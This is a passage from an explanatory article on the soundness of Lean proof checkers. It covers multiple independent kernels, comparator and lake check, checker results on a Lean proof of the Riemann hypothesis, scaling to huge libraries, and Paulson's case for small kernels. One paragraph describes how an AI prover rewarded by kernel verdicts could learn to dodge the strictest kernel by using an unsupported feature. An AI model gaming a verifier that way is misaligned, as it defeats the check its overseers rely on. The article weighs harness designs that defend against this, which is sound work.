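| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 20,000 | 300 hours |

Each independent kernel multiplies the protection against accidental errors. A patient attacker can search for a flaw in each kernel separately, so another kernel only adds to the work. The attacker must also combine the flaws in a single file that every kernel accepts. The Collatz proof did this by putting a term that nanoda wrongly accepted where the official kernel did not check it.

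Real kernels have a lot in common. Lean4Lean copied the official kernel's handling of inductive types, including its mistake. Con-ron deliberately follows con-leche. Some checkers in the Arena are modified versions of others, though kiota's description states that it isn't a fork of nanoda. Even people who write a kernel from scratch tend to learn the rules from the official source code, because no other source is complete. If the same language model writes several kernels, it may also get the same rule wrong in each. The 36 checkers therefore give much less protection than 36 independent ones would.

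One verified kernel in the group helps more than several unverified ones. If con-leche's proof is right, its algorithm has no programming mistake that leads to `False`, so an attacker would have to find a flaw in the compiler, the runtime or the theorem's assumptions. Con-ron makes compiler and runtime flaws much harder to exploit.

### Comparator and lake check

Lean's guidance says the check marks in the editor are enough for everyday use. It then describes progressively stricter checks: printing the axioms, replaying the compiled proof through the kernel, and running comparator with external checkers, which it calls the "gold standard".

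Comparator also checks the theorem's statement. It takes a challenge containing the trusted statements, with `sorry` in place of their proofs, and a solution containing the proofs. It tests whether the solution proves those statements under the same definitions, using only permitted axioms. This deals with Rute's example of a file that redefines the plus sign. Checking that file with more kernels wouldn't help, because they would all correctly accept the altered theorem.

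Lean 4.35.0, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1* (2026) dates to 12 October, made rechecking much simpler. The command `lake check` exports a project and runs the official kernel on it as a separate program in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. Another copy of the official kernel uses a hardened memory allocator, so that corrupted memory stops the program instead of causing a wrong answer.

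These tools protect users only if the checkers are up to date, as the Collatz proof showed with an outdated version of nanoda. De Moura says that Lean's developers now track nanoda daily and that Comparator Live, the public checking service, runs it by default.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude released in November 2026, gave the checkers a much harder test. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results on the evening of the announcement:

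| Check | Result that evening |
|---|---|
| Official kernel, replaying each compiled file | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda | Accepted, in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, development version | Accepted, in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Lean4Lean, built for the proof's version of Lean | Accepted all files, five of them only after a rerun |
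| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined |
| Lean4Lean, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Couldn't read the older core library |

The five reruns were long computations that had hit Lean4Lean's step limit, and they passed once Sutherland raised it. The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because it contains one reflexive inductive type, which they didn't support. A reflexive type has a constructor that takes a function returning elements of the type itself. Declining such a type is safe and isn't evidence against the proof. That both kernels stopped at the same place also shows how closely they are related.

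How to count these cases matters when a checker's verdict determines an AI prover's reward. If the harness ignores a kernel that declines, a prover could learn to bypass the strictest kernel by including a feature it doesn't support. If the harness requires every kernel to accept, some valid proofs will go unrewarded. Requiring acceptance seems better in training, where a lost reward does little harm. For a published theorem, people can look into why a kernel declined, as Sutherland did.

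### Libraries of tens of millions of lines

The exported Riemann proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, and Sutherland advises anyone who wants to run the full comparison to have about 100 gigabytes of memory. Other projects are growing quickly. De Moura gives these sizes:

| Project | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million |
| Tau Ceti, a newer library | Over 3 million |
| Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Over 13 million |
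| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | Over 50 million |
| Proposed libraries | Over 1 billion |

If checking time grew in proportion to length, con-leche would need about half an hour on eight threads for 50 million lines, and about 11 hours for a billion. This estimate is crude because some lines take far longer to check than others, but it suggests that processor time isn't the main obstacle. The bigger problem is that current tools write out and recheck the whole project each time, so a contributor who changed one lemma in a billion-line library would have to wait for everything else to be checked too.

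De Moura says the present approach doesn't scale to such sizes, and that the Lean FRO is working on binary export files and incremental checking. An incremental checker would keep the results for unchanged declarations and check only the new ones. It would have to make sure that old results still applied, since an attacker could try to change a definition that an already checked theorem depends on. Lean's August bug in the record of equality tests showed how a kernel can go wrong by reusing earlier results.

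### Paulson's case against large kernels

All this machinery exists because Lean's kernel does a lot. In July 2026, five days after the Collatz proof appeared, Paulson argued that the kernel should do less, because it includes things that users could derive from simpler principles.

Paulson works in a tradition that began with Robin Milner, who designed the programming language ML for building proof assistants. In these systems, a theorem is a value of a protected type. A program can use existing theorems freely, but it can create one only by calling the kernel's functions, each of which carries out a rule of inference. For example, one function takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". Since ML prevents other code from creating theorems, the system doesn't need to keep the proofs, and Paulson considers storing them a waste of memory.

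The logic in most of these systems is higher-order logic, also called simple type theory, in which types can't depend on numbers or other terms. It starts with very little, and inductive definitions come from a construction inside the logic. To define the even numbers, take the operation

```
F(S)  =  {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n in S}
```

F is monotone, meaning that a larger set S never gives a smaller F(S). We define `Even` as the set of numbers that belong to every S with F(S) contained in S. This definition needs no new kernel rules, and neither do the proofs that `Even` contains 0, that it contains n + 2 whenever it contains n, and that it supports induction. For induction, if a property holds for 0 and passes from n to n + 2, then the numbers with that property form one of the sets S, so every even number has it.

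A dangerous definition fails safely under this method. For the type `Bad`, the operation would send a set S to the set of functions from S to the empty set. That set contains one function when S is empty and none otherwise, so a larger S can give a smaller result. The operation therefore isn't monotone, and the construction fails. In Lean, by contrast, only the kernel's positivity check stops `Bad`.

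Recursive functions take more effort. The system starts from a well-founded relation, one with no infinite descending chains, and proves by induction that the desired function exists. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks and says he can see why developers avoid it. Isabelle/HOL now does it automatically for functions with pattern matching. Paulson doesn't claim that Isabelle is free of soundness bugs. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people whose main concern is soundness, and calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate" choice.

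### Replies to Paulson

De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, doesn't mention Paulson, but its defense of proof terms bears directly on his criticism. De Moura argues that they let a kernel work in isolation from the untrusted code that produced the proof. A protected type stops only programs that follow the language's rules. With a stored proof, a user can discard everything a suspicious program touched and check the proof again on another machine. This is a strong reply when an AI system has written both the proof and the metaprograms that produced it, but it matters less to someone who writes their own proofs.

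Paulson wasn't sure why dependent type theories couldn't also derive recursion from a simpler calculus. In the 1980s, he had himself derived a large class of terminating functions inside Martin-Löf type theory, a relative of Lean's theory. A later paper cited him as having extended the theory, although he had worked within it.

Breitner's lean-inductive-models partly answers this question. It shows that Lean can derive all its inductive types from five basic ones, but the computation rules become theorems. This matters little in higher-order logic, where no type depends on how a term computes, but it would be a serious loss in Lean. Suppose `t` is a particular tree with three nodes and `size` counts them. The kernel can currently compute that `LengthList Int (size t)` is the same type as `LengthList Int 3`. If the equations for `size` held only as theorems, users would have to convert between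 the two types by hand.

Breitner's tool suggests a compromise where the kernel still computes with the rules, but someone does Paulson's derivations to prove that the rules are safe. The kernel stays large, but a mistake in it is less dangerous because the consistency proof would fail.

Lean's history gives Paulson's view some support. Lean 3's kernel had no mutual or nested inductive types, and Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in it during its entire release history. But the AI models that searched Lean 4 for bugs in 2026 were never used on Lean 3. Some of the bugs they found had nothing to do with inductive types, so a smaller kernel would not have prevented them all.

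### Lean's kernel renovation

Lean's developers have since adopted part of Paulson's aim. Under issue #14977, the Kernel Logic Renovation, they are changing Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. According to de Moura, Adjedj had submitted several of the changes by mid-October 2026. He is also working on still simpler kernels, so that it is easier to confirm their specification is right. In December, Breitner described the renovation as having already improved the logic.

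Breitner reviews Adjedj's changes, makes the same changes in con-leche, and repairs con-leche's consistency proof. If a change had no model, he would find out when he couldn't repair the proof. This safeguard didn't exist when nested types were added to the kernel.
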